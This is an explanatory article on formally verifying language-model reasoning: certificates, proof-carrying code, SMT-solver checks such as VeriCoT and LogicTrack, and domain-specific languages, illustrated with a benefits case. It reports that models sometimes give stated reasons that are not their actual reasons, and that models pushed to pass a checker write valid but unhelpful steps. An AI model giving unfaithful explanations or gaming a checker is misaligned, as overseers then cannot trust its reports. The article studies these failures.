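# Formally checkable reasons for AI decisions and the role of domain-specific languages

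## What does it mean to check an AI's reasons?

A formally checkable reason is an argument for a decision, written in a language so exact that a simple program can confirm or reject the argument. The idea comes from mathematical logic and software engineering, and researchers now apply it to language models, the AI systems that read and write ordinary text. A language model can recommend that an office grant a benefit or that a bank refuse a loan. Before answering, it can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language, as a chain of thought. People can judge whether that text is convincing. If somebody first translates it into a formal language, a step called formalisation, a program can check part of it.

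The value of such a check depends on what it covers, as a small example shows. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about benefits to introduce its method for testing a chain of thought step by step. Under the example's rule, a child qualifies if the child is under 21 and lives with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. The model correctly advises that Charlie qualifies in 2023.

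### Why checking can be easier than finding

Someone who wants to show that 8051 is not prime could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and so on, and would try 22 primes before reaching 83, the first that works. Someone who already has the equation 8051 = 83 × 97 needs only one multiplication. The equation is a certificate, which is data that comes with an answer and lets a simple checker confirm the answer without trusting whoever produced it. The check is equally reliable whether the equation came from a careful mathematician, a buggy program or a lucky guess.

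The opposite claim, that a number is prime, needs a more sophisticated certificate. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 defend the claim that N = 474,397,531 is prime. The model first wrote a short program that tried every divisor up to about 21,781 and reported that N is prime, but a sceptic would have had to trust the program. When pressed further, the model produced the factorisation N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and a number a = 46,305,020. The checker confirms that a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N, and that a^((N−1)/p) does not, for each of the primes p = 2, 3, 5 and 251. A computer can do this quickly, but the result persuades only a reader who knows why those remainders imply that N is prime. The model therefore finally wrote a proof of the underlying theorem as well, in a form that a program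 could check.

Computer scientists had already built a design principle on this. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives that name to algorithms that return a certificate with every answer. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be painted in two colours so that every link joins points of different colours. If they can, the certificate is the colouring. If they can't, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so the starting point would need both. The checker only has to follow the links. Every network that can't be painted this way contains such a loop, but the user doesn't need to know that to check the loop the program returns.

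The principle grew out of a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. Since 1991 LEDA had included a program that decided whether a network could be drawn on paper without crossing lines. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's makers, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the bug. Afterwards they changed the program to justify a "yes" and also a "no", which it justified by identifying a part of the network that could not be drawn without crossings.

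A checker can have bugs too. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, looked at another LEDA algorithm, which picks as many links as possible from a network so that no two share an endpoint. The algorithm and its implementation fill 15 pages, and the checker fits on one. When they set out to prove the checker correct, they found that it never confirmed that the chosen links belonged to the network. This bug showed that the proof was needed, and the checker's short length made it feasible.

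Certificates become more interesting when the producer might be hostile. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that wants to run a small piece of machine code from a stranger inside its own core, where a mistake could corrupt everything. Their solution was proof-carrying code, which works like this:

1. The host publishes a safety policy, for example which parts of memory the visiting code may read and write.
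2. The producer sends the code along with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy.
3. The host works out, from the code it actually received, the logical formula that must hold if every memory access is to be legal, and checks that the enclosed proof establishes that formula.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the code at full speed with no further checks.

Tampering with the code or the proof in transit will usually break the match between them. It can go undetected only if the altered code still obeys the policy, in which case it does the host no harm. Necula and Lee tried the scheme on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives, and the check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds. Producing the proofs was harder, and although they automated it for their filters, they did not expect full automation in general. The guarantee covers only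 the policy, so a filter with a valid proof of memory safety can still select the wrong messages.

*Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) extends the scheme to machine learning, with AI systems that return certificates along with their results. In Charlie's case, the benefits office would be the host, the benefit rule would be the policy, and the model's argument would take the place of the untrusted code. One large difference is that machine code already has an exact meaning, whereas somebody has to give "lives with a parent" an exact meaning before anything can be proved about it. Much of the difficulty of checking an AI's reasons comes from this step.

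### The refutation test

A premise is a statement that an argument takes as given. The argument for Charlie's benefit needs four of them:

1. Charlie was born in 2005.
2. Charlie lives with Bob, and Bob is Charlie's parent.
3. A person's age in any year is at most that year minus the year of birth.
4. Anyone who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies.

The case file supplies the birth year and the household, and the rule supplies the age limit. The statement about ages is common knowledge that people rarely write down, but a program needs it.

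Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are all true. Nobody can go through every imaginable situation to confirm this directly. The usual method is to look for a single counterexample, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. If none can exist, the premises entail the conclusion. Writing Φ for the premises taken together and q for the conclusion:

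Φ ⊨ q exactly when Φ ∧ ¬q is unsatisfiable,

where ⊨ stands for "entails", ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not", and "unsatisfiable" means that the statements cannot all be true together. So suppose that Charlie does not qualify. By the rule, he must then be 21 or older or else not live with a parent. He does live with a parent, so he must be at least 21. But 2023 − 2005 = 18, so he is at most 18. No number is both, the supposition fails, and the advice follows from the premises.

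An SMT solver is a program that carries out this test automatically, deciding whether a set of logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together. Feng and Weir's group use one called Z3. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes a typical solver as having two parts: a Boolean solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not", and a theory solver, which handles a particular subject such as arithmetic. In Charlie's case, the Boolean solver would reduce the statements to "he is at least 21 and at most 18", and the arithmetic solver would reject that combination.

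When the statements can all be true, the solver can return a situation that makes them true, which anyone can inspect. If the file had left out that Bob is Charlie's parent, for example, the solver might return a situation in which Bob is unrelated to Charlie and Charlie does not qualify, and the official would see what was missing. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an "unsatisfiable" answer gives the official nothing to inspect, and solvers are sometimes wrong. Philipp found such errors in Z3 itself, and his extended version of Z3 writes a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. When inequalities conflict, the certificate gives a multiplier for each one. Here both multipliers are 1, so adding 21 ≤ age to age ≤ 18 and cancelling the age leaves 21 ≤ 18, which a few lines of code can recognise as false. *ProofSketcher* (2026) applies the same policy to the reasoning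 of language models, accepting a solver's verdict only if a small independent checker has passed its certificate.

Running the test twice, once with the conclusion and once with its negation, is useful because the two results together distinguish four situations. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach.

| Premises plus the conclusion | Premises plus its negation | Verdict |
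|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises entail the conclusion |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The premises contradict the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | The premises leave the matter open |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises contradict each other |

The refutation test is misleading when the premises contradict each other, so a full check also confirms that the premises can all be true together. Suppose the file gives Charlie's birth year as 2005 on one page and 1995 on another. No situation makes all the premises true, so none makes them true and the conclusion false. The test therefore "proves" that he qualifies, and it would also "prove" that he does not.

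Open cases matter for a different reason, which is that they can reveal a missing premise. Suppose an applicant lives alone and a model advises refusing her. The rule uses "if" rather than "only if", so the refusal does not follow from the premises, and another rule might entitle her. The rule by itself can support an approval, but anyone who wants a formal proof of the refusal has to add, and defend, the premise that there is no other way to qualify.

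Some arguments are too intricate for a solver to settle by itself, but they can be checked in a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle. A person or an AI writes out the full proof, and a small core called the kernel checks it. Alkassar's group explain that Isabelle's kernel offers only a small number of rules for constructing theorems. Isabelle also has powerful automatic methods, but their results must go through those rules, so a bug in a method cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel is sound.

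Few benefits officers want to read the input of either kind of program, which is one reason designers often put a domain-specific language, or DSL, between the officer and the program. A DSL is a small formal language with a fixed vocabulary and exact meaning, built for one kind of problem. Operating systems used one for packet filters before Necula and Lee proposed their alternative. A DSL for benefits might have words only for ages, dates and households, and Charlie's rule might read "qualifies if age < 21 and lives_with parent". An official can compare that line with the text of the rule, and a program can translate it into the solver's notation without guessing.

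### Four properties of a reason

If the solver confirms that Charlie's premises entail the conclusion, the argument is valid. It may still lack three other properties that people tend to assume come with validity. It lacks grounding if its premises have no support in the source documents, the facts of the case or accepted knowledge. It lacks translation faithfulness if its formal version differs in meaning from the original words. It lacks causal faithfulness if the stated reasons did not produce the decision.

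Other authors make some of the same distinctions. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, separates validity from groundedness and adds that a single step can fail several criteria at once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats validity and faithfulness to the model's actual process as two separate things to measure. Translation becomes an issue only once someone has produced a formal version. The clearest way to see that the four properties are independent is to alter Charlie's case in four ways, each time damaging one property and leaving the rest intact.

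A model's reasoning can fail on validity alone. Suppose the model reasons that Charlie is at most 18, that people under 21 who live with a parent qualify, and that Charlie therefore qualifies. All three statements are true, the formal version matches the words, and the model did decide on this basis, without considering where Charlie lives. But the conclusion does not follow from the premises, and the solver finds a counterexample in which Charlie has his own flat.

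Grounding fails if the file lists Bob as Charlie's uncle but the model writes "his parent". The argument is valid, the formal version matches what the model wrote, and the model did rely on it, but a premise is false. A solver will not detect this because it takes premises as given. Feng's team note that their method could list "the sky is purple" as a premise, and they ask a second language model to judge whether each premise is acceptable. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a medical version of the problem. A system splits its recommendation into separate claims and reports 95% support for them overall. That score counts only support, so it does not show that the drug label the system retrieved contradicts the claim that the patient's kidney function is within the drug's safe range.

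Translation can fail even when nothing else does. With the original file and argument unchanged, the formal rule might be mistranslated as "anyone under 21 who lives with someone who is a parent qualifies". Bob is a parent, so the proof succeeds. The statements in the argument are true, the formal argument is valid, and the model's stated reasons are its real ones. But the program has checked a different rule from the one in the book, and it would also approve a 19-year-old lodger whose landlady has children.

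In the last variant, the argument's words and formulas are unchanged, but the file also contains a caseworker's note saying that Charlie seems deserving, and this note determined the model's decision. Without the note, the same model advises refusal, given the same facts and rule. The argument is correct but played no part in the decision. Causal faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish because nobody can directly observe how a model reaches its decisions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that researchers rely on indirect tests whose results can differ between tasks and models. Bowers and Ludäscher cite several experiments in which the reasons models gave were not their actual reasons.

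Charlie is entitled to the benefit in every variant except the one with the uncle. An office that only compared the model's answers with the correct ones would catch the failure in that variant and miss the other failures. Nwadike and colleagues similarly complain that a score for correct final answers on benchmarks, the standard tests for language models, does little to show what went wrong along the way, or whether anything did.

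Koomullil makes another distinction, which limits what any of these checks can establish. He tries to verify only that an output meets a stated specification, given certain inputs. Verifying that a diagnosis or a legal brief is correct about the world would require a formal description of the world. In Charlie's case, a certificate can establish that he qualifies if the file is accurate and the formal rule is the right one, but not that he really lives at Bob's address.

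### Explanation or evidence?

People who ask a machine for its reasons may want to know how it arrived at its answer, which an explanation of the process can tell them, or whether the answer is right, which calls for a certificate. Bowers and Ludäscher borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery and the context of justification. If a chemist thinks of a molecule's structure in a dream, the dream explains how the chemist came up with the structure but is not evidence that it is correct.

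Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, asked why so many experiments had failed to show that explanations help people who make decisions with AI advice. They give the example of an AI that tells you whether a maze has a way through. If it also highlights the path, you can trace the path and be sure. If it instead reports which features of the maze influenced it most, you still can't tell whether the answer is right. They collected 29 results from earlier studies and checked whether the person and AI together did better than either could alone. The pair did better in all five cases where the explanation let people verify the answer. In 21 of the other 24 the pair did not, and in the remaining three the AI's recommendation and confidence level helped just as much without any explanation.

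The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after seeing the results. They conclude that for individual decisions it hardly matters whether an explanation reflects the AI's real process. An example in Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) suggests that it can matter a great deal. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and believes that the account describes how the system works. If it does not, they write, this may be the worst case of all. The two positions can be reconciled by considering whether the answer itself can be verified. Nobody can verify at sentencing that a person will reoffend, so the judge has only the account of the process to go on. An official with Charlie's file and the rule can verify the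 answer, and so has less need to know how the AI reached it.

The form an explanation should take depends on what the reader has to do with it. The official needs a certificate that links each premise to the page of the file it came from, because the solver cannot check the premises against the file. Charlie has little use for logical notation. If the office turns him down, he needs the premises in plain words so that he can find the false one and object that Bob is his father, not his uncle. What happened inside the model matters little to him if the rule settles his case. It matters more when the rule leaves room for discretion, because there may then be no single right answer to check the decision against.

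An auditor needs more than proofs of individual decisions. Every approval in the office could come with a flawless proof while the model passes over equally eligible applicants from one part of town, and no individual proof would show it. The auditor has to find out what causes the model's recommendations across many cases. Developers have a similar need, because they want to know how the model will behave on files it has not seen yet. Fok and Weld allow that explanations of an AI's process may well be useful for finding bugs and for judging whether its reasoning will carry over to new cases.

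## How can a machine check a model's argument step by step?

A chain of thought is prose, and the refutation test works only on formulas. Before a solver can help, something has to translate each sentence and supply the premises that the model left unsaid. VeriCoT, the method behind Charlie's example, uses a language model for both jobs and Z3 for the logic. It goes through the chain in order and keeps a list of established statements, which starts out empty. Every step goes through the same procedure:

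1. A language model translates the step into a formula, using the vocabulary of earlier steps. If the vocabulary lacks a word, such as "age", the model declares a new one and tries again, up to three times. A step that still has no formula gets the label "untranslatable".
2. Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the negation of the formula. If they do, the label is "contradiction".
3. Z3 tests whether the established statements entail the formula itself. If they do, the step passes and joins the list.
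4. If they entail neither, a premise may be missing. A language model proposes supporting premises from the question, the source document or common sense, and translates those too. VeriCoT drops any that conflict with the list. If the remaining premises and the list together entail the formula, the step passes. If not, the label is "ungrounded".

The chain passes only if every step does. When Feng and colleagues have a language model judge the premises, the model checks whether the document supports the premises taken from it and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable in context.

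The label "ungrounded" applies to a step that lacks support in the file. It also applies when a step's premises are all true and documented but its conclusion doesn't follow from them, since no acceptable premise could be added to make it follow.

### Charlie's case in formulas

The model's argument for Charlie has four steps. Below, F marks the formula for a step and P marks a premise that VeriCoT adds to support it. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is" and → means "if … then".

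The model begins by restating the facts:

F₁: birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

The list is empty, so nothing entails F₁ yet. The language model finds the same facts in the question and adds them as premise P₁. The step passes trivially because P₁ is identical to F₁.

Next comes Charlie's age:

F₂: age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18

To Z3, "age" is a bare symbol with no connection to "birthYear", and nothing so far prevents Charlie from being 500 years old. The language model supplies the connection:

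P₂: ∀x, y: age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

For Charlie in 2023 this gives at most 18, and the step passes.

The model then states the rule, but not quite as the rule book has it:

F₃: ∀x: (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)

The book sets the limit at 21:

P₃: ∀x: (age(x, 2023) < 21 ∧ ∃y: (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)

Anyone who is at most 18 is also under 21, so P₃ entails F₃. The model's narrower version would be wrong as a summary of the rule, but it follows from the rule, which is enough for this argument.

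The conclusion, F₄, is Qualifies(charlie). It passes without new premises, because F₁ supplies the parent, F₂ the age and F₃ the rule.

If the model had written "at most 15" instead of "at most 18", VeriCoT would label this false step "ungrounded" under Feng and colleagues' own formulas, although they say it would report a contradiction with P₂. P₂ sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age. An age of 14 satisfies both P₂ and the false step, so the two don't contradict each other. An age of 17 satisfies P₂ but not the false step, so P₂ doesn't entail the step either.

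A contradiction requires a lower bound as well. A person's age can fall short of the difference in years by at most one, which happens when the birthday is still to come:

∀x, y: age(x, y) ≥ y − birthYear(x) − 1

Charlie is then at least 17, so cannot be at most 15. VeriCoT tests for contradictions before it looks for new premises, so it detects this one only if the lower bound is already on its list when it checks the false step. The step fails either way, but the label matters because a model revising its argument will respond differently to "this lacks support" than to "this is false".

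### Three failures and their repairs

Feng and colleagues give a real example of each label. In each case, they returned the error to the model, which revised its argument until it passed.

The "ungrounded" example is a puzzle with made-up facts. A mouse eats a tiger, and a series of rules leads from there to the conclusion that the mouse visits a rabbit. The model's reasoning is correct but includes a claim that there are no other eating relationships. VeriCoT finds no support for this claim, which is false as VeriCoT formalised it, because in the puzzle the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT labels the claim "ungrounded" rather than "contradiction" because it formalises facts only when a step needs them, and no step had needed the fact about the rabbit and the dog. The chain passed after the model removed the claim.

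The "untranslatable" example comes from tax law. Alice, an American employer, has paid Bob for agricultural labour, and the question is whether a certain section applies. The model's answer is yes, with the caveat that "there might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's logic cannot express that something might be true, so the model repaired the chain by deleting the caveat. This is harmless if the caveat was padding, but a lawyer might have found it the most useful sentence in the answer.

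The "contradiction" example is more troubling, because the repair didn't remove the problem. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a kind of pore in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. The model writes that these pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular weight, and later that they admit large therapeutic molecules. A common-sense premise puts the large molecules above 1,000 daltons, and Z3 finds the conflict. In its second attempt, the model argues from one particular pore, Cx43. The new formulas include these statements:

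- Cx43 is a connexin hemichannel.
- Anything that passes through a connexin hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons.
- Macromolecules pass through Cx43.
- Macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.

These four statements imply that if any Cx43 pore exists, macromolecules do not. They still pass Z3's consistency test, because all four would be true in a world without macromolecules. A consistency test rejects only premises that no situation can satisfy, so it can pass premises that are plainly false in the actual world.

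### How many chains pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ, 367 tax-law questions from SARA and 400 puzzles from ProofWriter, which consists of small made-up sets of facts and rules. In the table, the pass rate, or coverage, is the share of chains in which every step passed. Precision is the share of passing chains that ended in the right answer, and task accuracy is the share of all chains that did. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

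| Test set | Pass rate | Precision | Task accuracy | Right answers among chains that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

The model answered 80 out of every 100 tax questions correctly. About 13 of those answers came with a verified argument and about 67 did not. Of the 20 wrong answers, 2 came with a verified argument and 18 did not.

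Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer. This holds for ProofWriter, where about 181 chains passed and 170 of them were correct, compared with the 137 expected from the model's general accuracy. The evidence is thin for tax law, where only about 56 chains passed and 49 were correct. The expected number was 45, and a difference of four could easily be luck. The difference is even smaller on BioASQ. A failed check is also almost useless for predicting a wrong answer on these two sets, since the failed chains were correct nearly as often as the average chain. An office that rejected every unverified answer would lose 67 correct answers to avoid 18 wrong ones.

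Most of the coverage comes from the search for unstated premises. When Feng's team turned it off, the pass rate on SARA fell from 15.2% to 0.6%. Letting the model see its errors and try again mostly produced better arguments for the same answers. After revision, 25.2% of the SARA tax chains passed, but accuracy rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose by 15 points while accuracy fell slightly.

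All of these figures come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2, a 2024 model that both wrote the arguments and translated them. A newer model would probably make fewer translation errors, so the pass rates are a poor guide to what the method could achieve today. Some failures would remain with any translator, because the logic can't express sentences like the caveat about jurisdiction.

### Checking while the model writes

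VeriCoT checks a finished chain, by which time an early mistake may have spoiled everything after it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as soon as the model has written it and make the model go back if it fails. The model has to write each step in three parts, namely the premises it uses, any background knowledge it adds, and the conclusion. A translator turns the premises and background knowledge into a set of formulas Φ and the conclusion into a formula q. The step then gets a score:

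score = λ · R_fidelity + (1 − λ) · R_verify

R_fidelity is 1 if Φ draws only on the given premises and acceptable background knowledge, and if its statements can all be true together. Otherwise it is 0. A language model makes most of this assessment. R_verify comes from the solver Z3, and is 1 if Φ entails q, and 0 if Φ entails the opposite or the translator never produces a usable formula. If Z3 can establish neither q nor its opposite, R_verify is a number α between 0 and 1, because the step may be too hard for the solver. λ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

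A step passes if it scores at least 0.8 and the average for the chain so far is at least 0.5. With λ = 0.5, a step that fails either part outright scores at most 0.5 and is rejected. A step with sound premises that Z3 cannot decide scores 0.5 + 0.5α, which reaches 0.8 only if α is at least 0.6. When a step fails, the model gets a short description of the problem and rewrites the chain from that point. If two attempts fail, the program keeps the better one and moves on, so a finished chain may contain steps that never passed.

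Hu's team tested seven small or lightweight models on eight sets of reasoning problems. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of problems with both a right answer and a fully verified chain rose from 21.5% to 46.6% on average, and accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, that share rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 32.8%, but accuracy rose only from 55.1% to 56.8%.

In many individual cases, the two measures moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. Accuracy fell in 18 of the 56 combinations of model and test set. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed the check dropped from 46% to 16%, while its accuracy dropped from 62% to 55%. On the science questions of QASC, Llama's share of failed steps fell from 45% to 16% and its accuracy from 85% to 75%. Sometimes more steps failed with LogicTrack than without it.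 For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on SARA, the share was 55% without LogicTrack and 68% with it.

One likely reason is that a step can be valid without helping to answer the question. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a puzzle asks whether Sally is bitter, and the model deduces that she is not opaque. This follows from the premises but is irrelevant to the question. A solver can't distinguish useful deductions from useless ones, so a model pushed to write steps that pass may choose safe steps that don't help.

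### Training on the solver's verdicts

Checking every step with a solver takes time, so researchers have tried to train models whose steps pass more often. Hu and colleagues collected about 6,000 arguments from LogicTrack, many of which included a faulty step, a special marker for going back, and a corrected continuation. Training on these arguments improved the models' answers but did not make their steps pass more often. Llama's accuracy rose to 68.1%, well above LogicTrack's own, but 43% of its steps failed the check, compared with 42% before training. Mistral-7B's failure rate rose from 38% to 46%.

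Rewarding the steps directly works better. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, first reasons in ordinary language and then writes a structured summary. Each entry in the summary gives a conclusion as a formula, the earlier statements it depends on (fewer than five) and the rule of inference. The model doesn't have to write any proofs, because an automatic prover checks whether each conclusion follows from the statements listed with it. The reward depends on the result:

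| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer, every step verified | 1.0 |
| Right answer, some step not verified | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, correct format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0.0 |

For comparison, the same model was trained with a reward that depended only on the format and the final answer. On hard problems, this version gave the right answer 91.3% of the time, but only 22.0% of its outputs had both a right answer and sound reasoning. In one output, it reasoned that Miracle is community-oriented, hence not self-centred, hence selfless, although nothing in the puzzle justified treating "not self-centred" and "selfless" as the same thing. With the solver in the reward, accuracy was 93.0% and soundness 76.1%. On a set of even harder problems, adding the solver raised soundness from 11.9% to 56.1%.

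This depended on the summary format. When Chen's team had the model write complete Lean proofs instead, only 13.8% of its outputs on the hard problems earned the full reward. The proofs that worked were usually a single all-purpose command that bore little resemblance to the reasoning it was supposed to confirm.

The improvement in soundness is large, but the solver didn't measure it. The solver checks only the summary, so it can miss mistakes in the prose above. Chen and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assess the full reasoning, and they checked its verdicts by hand on ten outputs from each method. They found the verdicts accurate but slightly strict. Five of the ten outputs from the solver-trained model still contained an invalid deduction. The problems also came with their premises already in formal notation, which made the task considerably easier than it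 would be in a benefits office, where someone would first have to translate the rule book and the file.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, trained models to call formal tools while reasoning and to use the results as they continued. Before that, they measured how often ordinary reasoning goes wrong. A formal check disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains that reached the right answer and 52.4% in chains that reached a wrong one. Some of these steps may have been mistranslated rather than wrong, because a model had to formalise them before they could be checked.

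Across six sets of problems, a model trained on examples with formal checks averaged 49.8% accuracy, while one trained on the same problems in prose alone averaged about 36%. But the reward in the later reinforcement stage depends on the format, the use of tools and the final answer, not on whether each step was valid. The training therefore produces a model that uses a solver well, but it doesn't ensure that every step has passed the solver's check. Cao's team also found that too much formality hurt mathematical performance. When they required an explicit verdict after every step, models guessed sums and asked the solver to confirm them instead of adding the numbers up. The team then relaxed the requirement so that models could simply calculate.

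*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to translate text into better input for SMT solvers. If a model drops a premise or reverses an entailment in the translation, the solver can return a valid result for the wrong problem. After training, the formal versions stayed closer to the original text and passed for trivial reasons less often.

### When the subject is already formal

Arguments about computer programs ought to be easier to check than arguments about benefits, because, as with proof-carrying code, the subject already has an exact meaning. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, split the task into two conditions:

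code semantics ⇒ the model's claims

the model's claims ⇒ the property in question

The model's claims about the code, such as that line 12 uses a variable from line 3, must be true (grounding), and they must be enough to establish the answer (validity). A program can't check facts about Charlie's household, but a compiler or an analysis tool could extract the facts about code directly. Sistla's team left this for later work and checked only validity.

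Researchers began with 20 real bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. A model explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations to be correct. The model then translated its explanations into simple facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "the value of x flows to y". An automated checker confirmed 18 of the 88 correct explanations. The model often left out facts when translating, so the researchers ran the translation five times and pooled the results. This raised the number of confirmed explanations to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. The checker confirmed none of the incorrect explanations.

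They also asked whether pairs of programs were equivalent. In one pair, both programs search a piece of text, testing in opposite orders whether the position is still within the text and whether the character there marks the end. The program that tests the character first can read memory beyond the end of the text, but the model classified the two as equivalent. The checker compared which operations depended on which tests and found the difference.

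Over 20 pairs the model was wrong eight times, and the checker caught six of the errors. That count overstates how well the checker works, because it returns "not equivalent" whenever it can't establish equivalence, as happened for 17 of the 20 pairs. It rejected all 12 pairs that really differed, but also five of the eight that were equivalent. In one of those five, a programmer had rewritten a list of cases as a series of "if" statements, and the vocabulary of facts was too coarse to show that the two versions were equivalent. Translation is easier when the subject matter is exact, but the checker can still reason only about what its vocabulary can express.

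### Solvers, model judges and step scorers

Developers can avoid translation by having a language model read the argument and judge each step. They can also use labels from people or other models to train a process reward model, which scores each step. Both kinds of model work on any text and return a verdict on every step, including the caveat about jurisdiction that VeriCoT couldn't handle. But Chen and colleagues point out that labelling steps by hand is too expensive on a large scale, and Sistla and colleagues note that a model judge can hallucinate just like the model it is judging.

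A solver can also guarantee that a conclusion holds in every situation the premises allow, or give a counterexample if it doesn't. In a small problem from Cao and colleagues, Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. The question is whether Bob or Diana scores higher. A model concluded in fluent prose that Diana does, and a judge might well agree, since the argument is structured like a valid one and mentions all the facts. A solver can show that the conclusion doesn't follow by giving a counterexample anyone can check. If Alice scores 10, Bob 8, Charlie 1 and Diana 2, every premise is true but Bob scores higher than Diana.

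It is less certain whether this leads to more correct answers. Hu and colleagues ran LogicTrack on the tax questions, switching off one part of its score at a time. The fidelity part relies mainly on a model judge.

| Signal | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | GPT-4o-mini: steps that failed | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: steps that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 32.6% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
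| Fidelity only | 71.0% | 37.2% | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Solver only | 73.2% | 15.8% | 62.5% | 7.9% |
| Both | 73.2% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 9.9% |

The judge and the solver gave about the same accuracy. The comparison doesn't include a version that goes back at random, so some of the gain may have come simply from having another try. The solver did better on the share of steps that pass, partly because the same kind of check both guided the search and measured the outcome. This experiment gives little reason to prefer a solver when only the right answer matters, but an argument that passes a solver is worth having for someone who must defend the answer to an applicant or a court, even if accuracy is the same.

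Even with a solver, a language model still makes several decisions. In both VeriCoT and LogicTrack, a model translates the steps, chooses the missing premises and judges whether they are acceptable. In the tax example, VeriCoT accepted the step about the section's scope because the model had supplied the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour. It classified this premise as common sense, although it was the legal question in dispute. The step follows trivially from that premise, so the argument depends on whether the judge assesses the premise correctly. On the tax questions, the judge found only 84% of VeriCoT's common-sense premises acceptable. Hu's team instructed their judge to be lenient and to flag only direct, unambiguous conflicts.

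Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) propose in *Abductive Vibe Coding* that a person should make the decisions a solver can't, but that these decisions should be as small as possible. They have not yet tested the idea. In their example, Alice wants a program that flags suspicious bank accounts and gives its reasons without accusing anyone. No solver can decide what counts as an accusation, so the AI that wrote the program breaks the claim "its reasons are never accusatory" into two smaller claims, that the program can produce only seven sentences and that none of them is accusatory. A solver confirms that the two claims together imply the original, and an analysis of the code can confirm that there are only seven sentences. Alice then has to read the seven sentences and decide whether any of them is accusatory.

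## What does a domain-specific language add between prose and logic?

In VeriCoT, the language model declares a new formal word, such as "age", whenever a step needs one. For the next applicant it might declare "yearsOld" instead, and a reader would have to work out again what each word means. The designer of a domain-specific language makes these choices once, before the model processes any case. The designer can fix the words, the kinds of thing each word applies to, the kinds of step an argument may contain, and the exact meaning of every expression.

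### What the restrictions achieve

A fixed vocabulary leaves fewer ways to misstate something. *Logic.py* (Kesseli, O'Hearn and Cabral, 2025) describes a language for logic puzzles, which often include rules such as "no two people have the same phone". In an SMT solver's own notation, a language model has to write that for every x and y, if x and y are distinct, then x's phone is not y's phone. If it leaves out the condition that x and y are distinct, the statement can't be satisfied, because x and y can then be the same person. In Logic.py, the model writes the word "Unique" next to the property, and a program supplies the full formula.

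A benefits language could prevent one of the translation errors in Charlie's case, where the rule also approved a 19-year-old lodger because his landlady had children. In raw logic, the translator has to state that the young person lives with somebody and that this somebody is the young person's own parent. A built-in phrase, "lives_with parent", makes that connection automatically. The designer could still define the phrase wrongly, and the mistake would then affect every case, but an expert has to check the definition only once.

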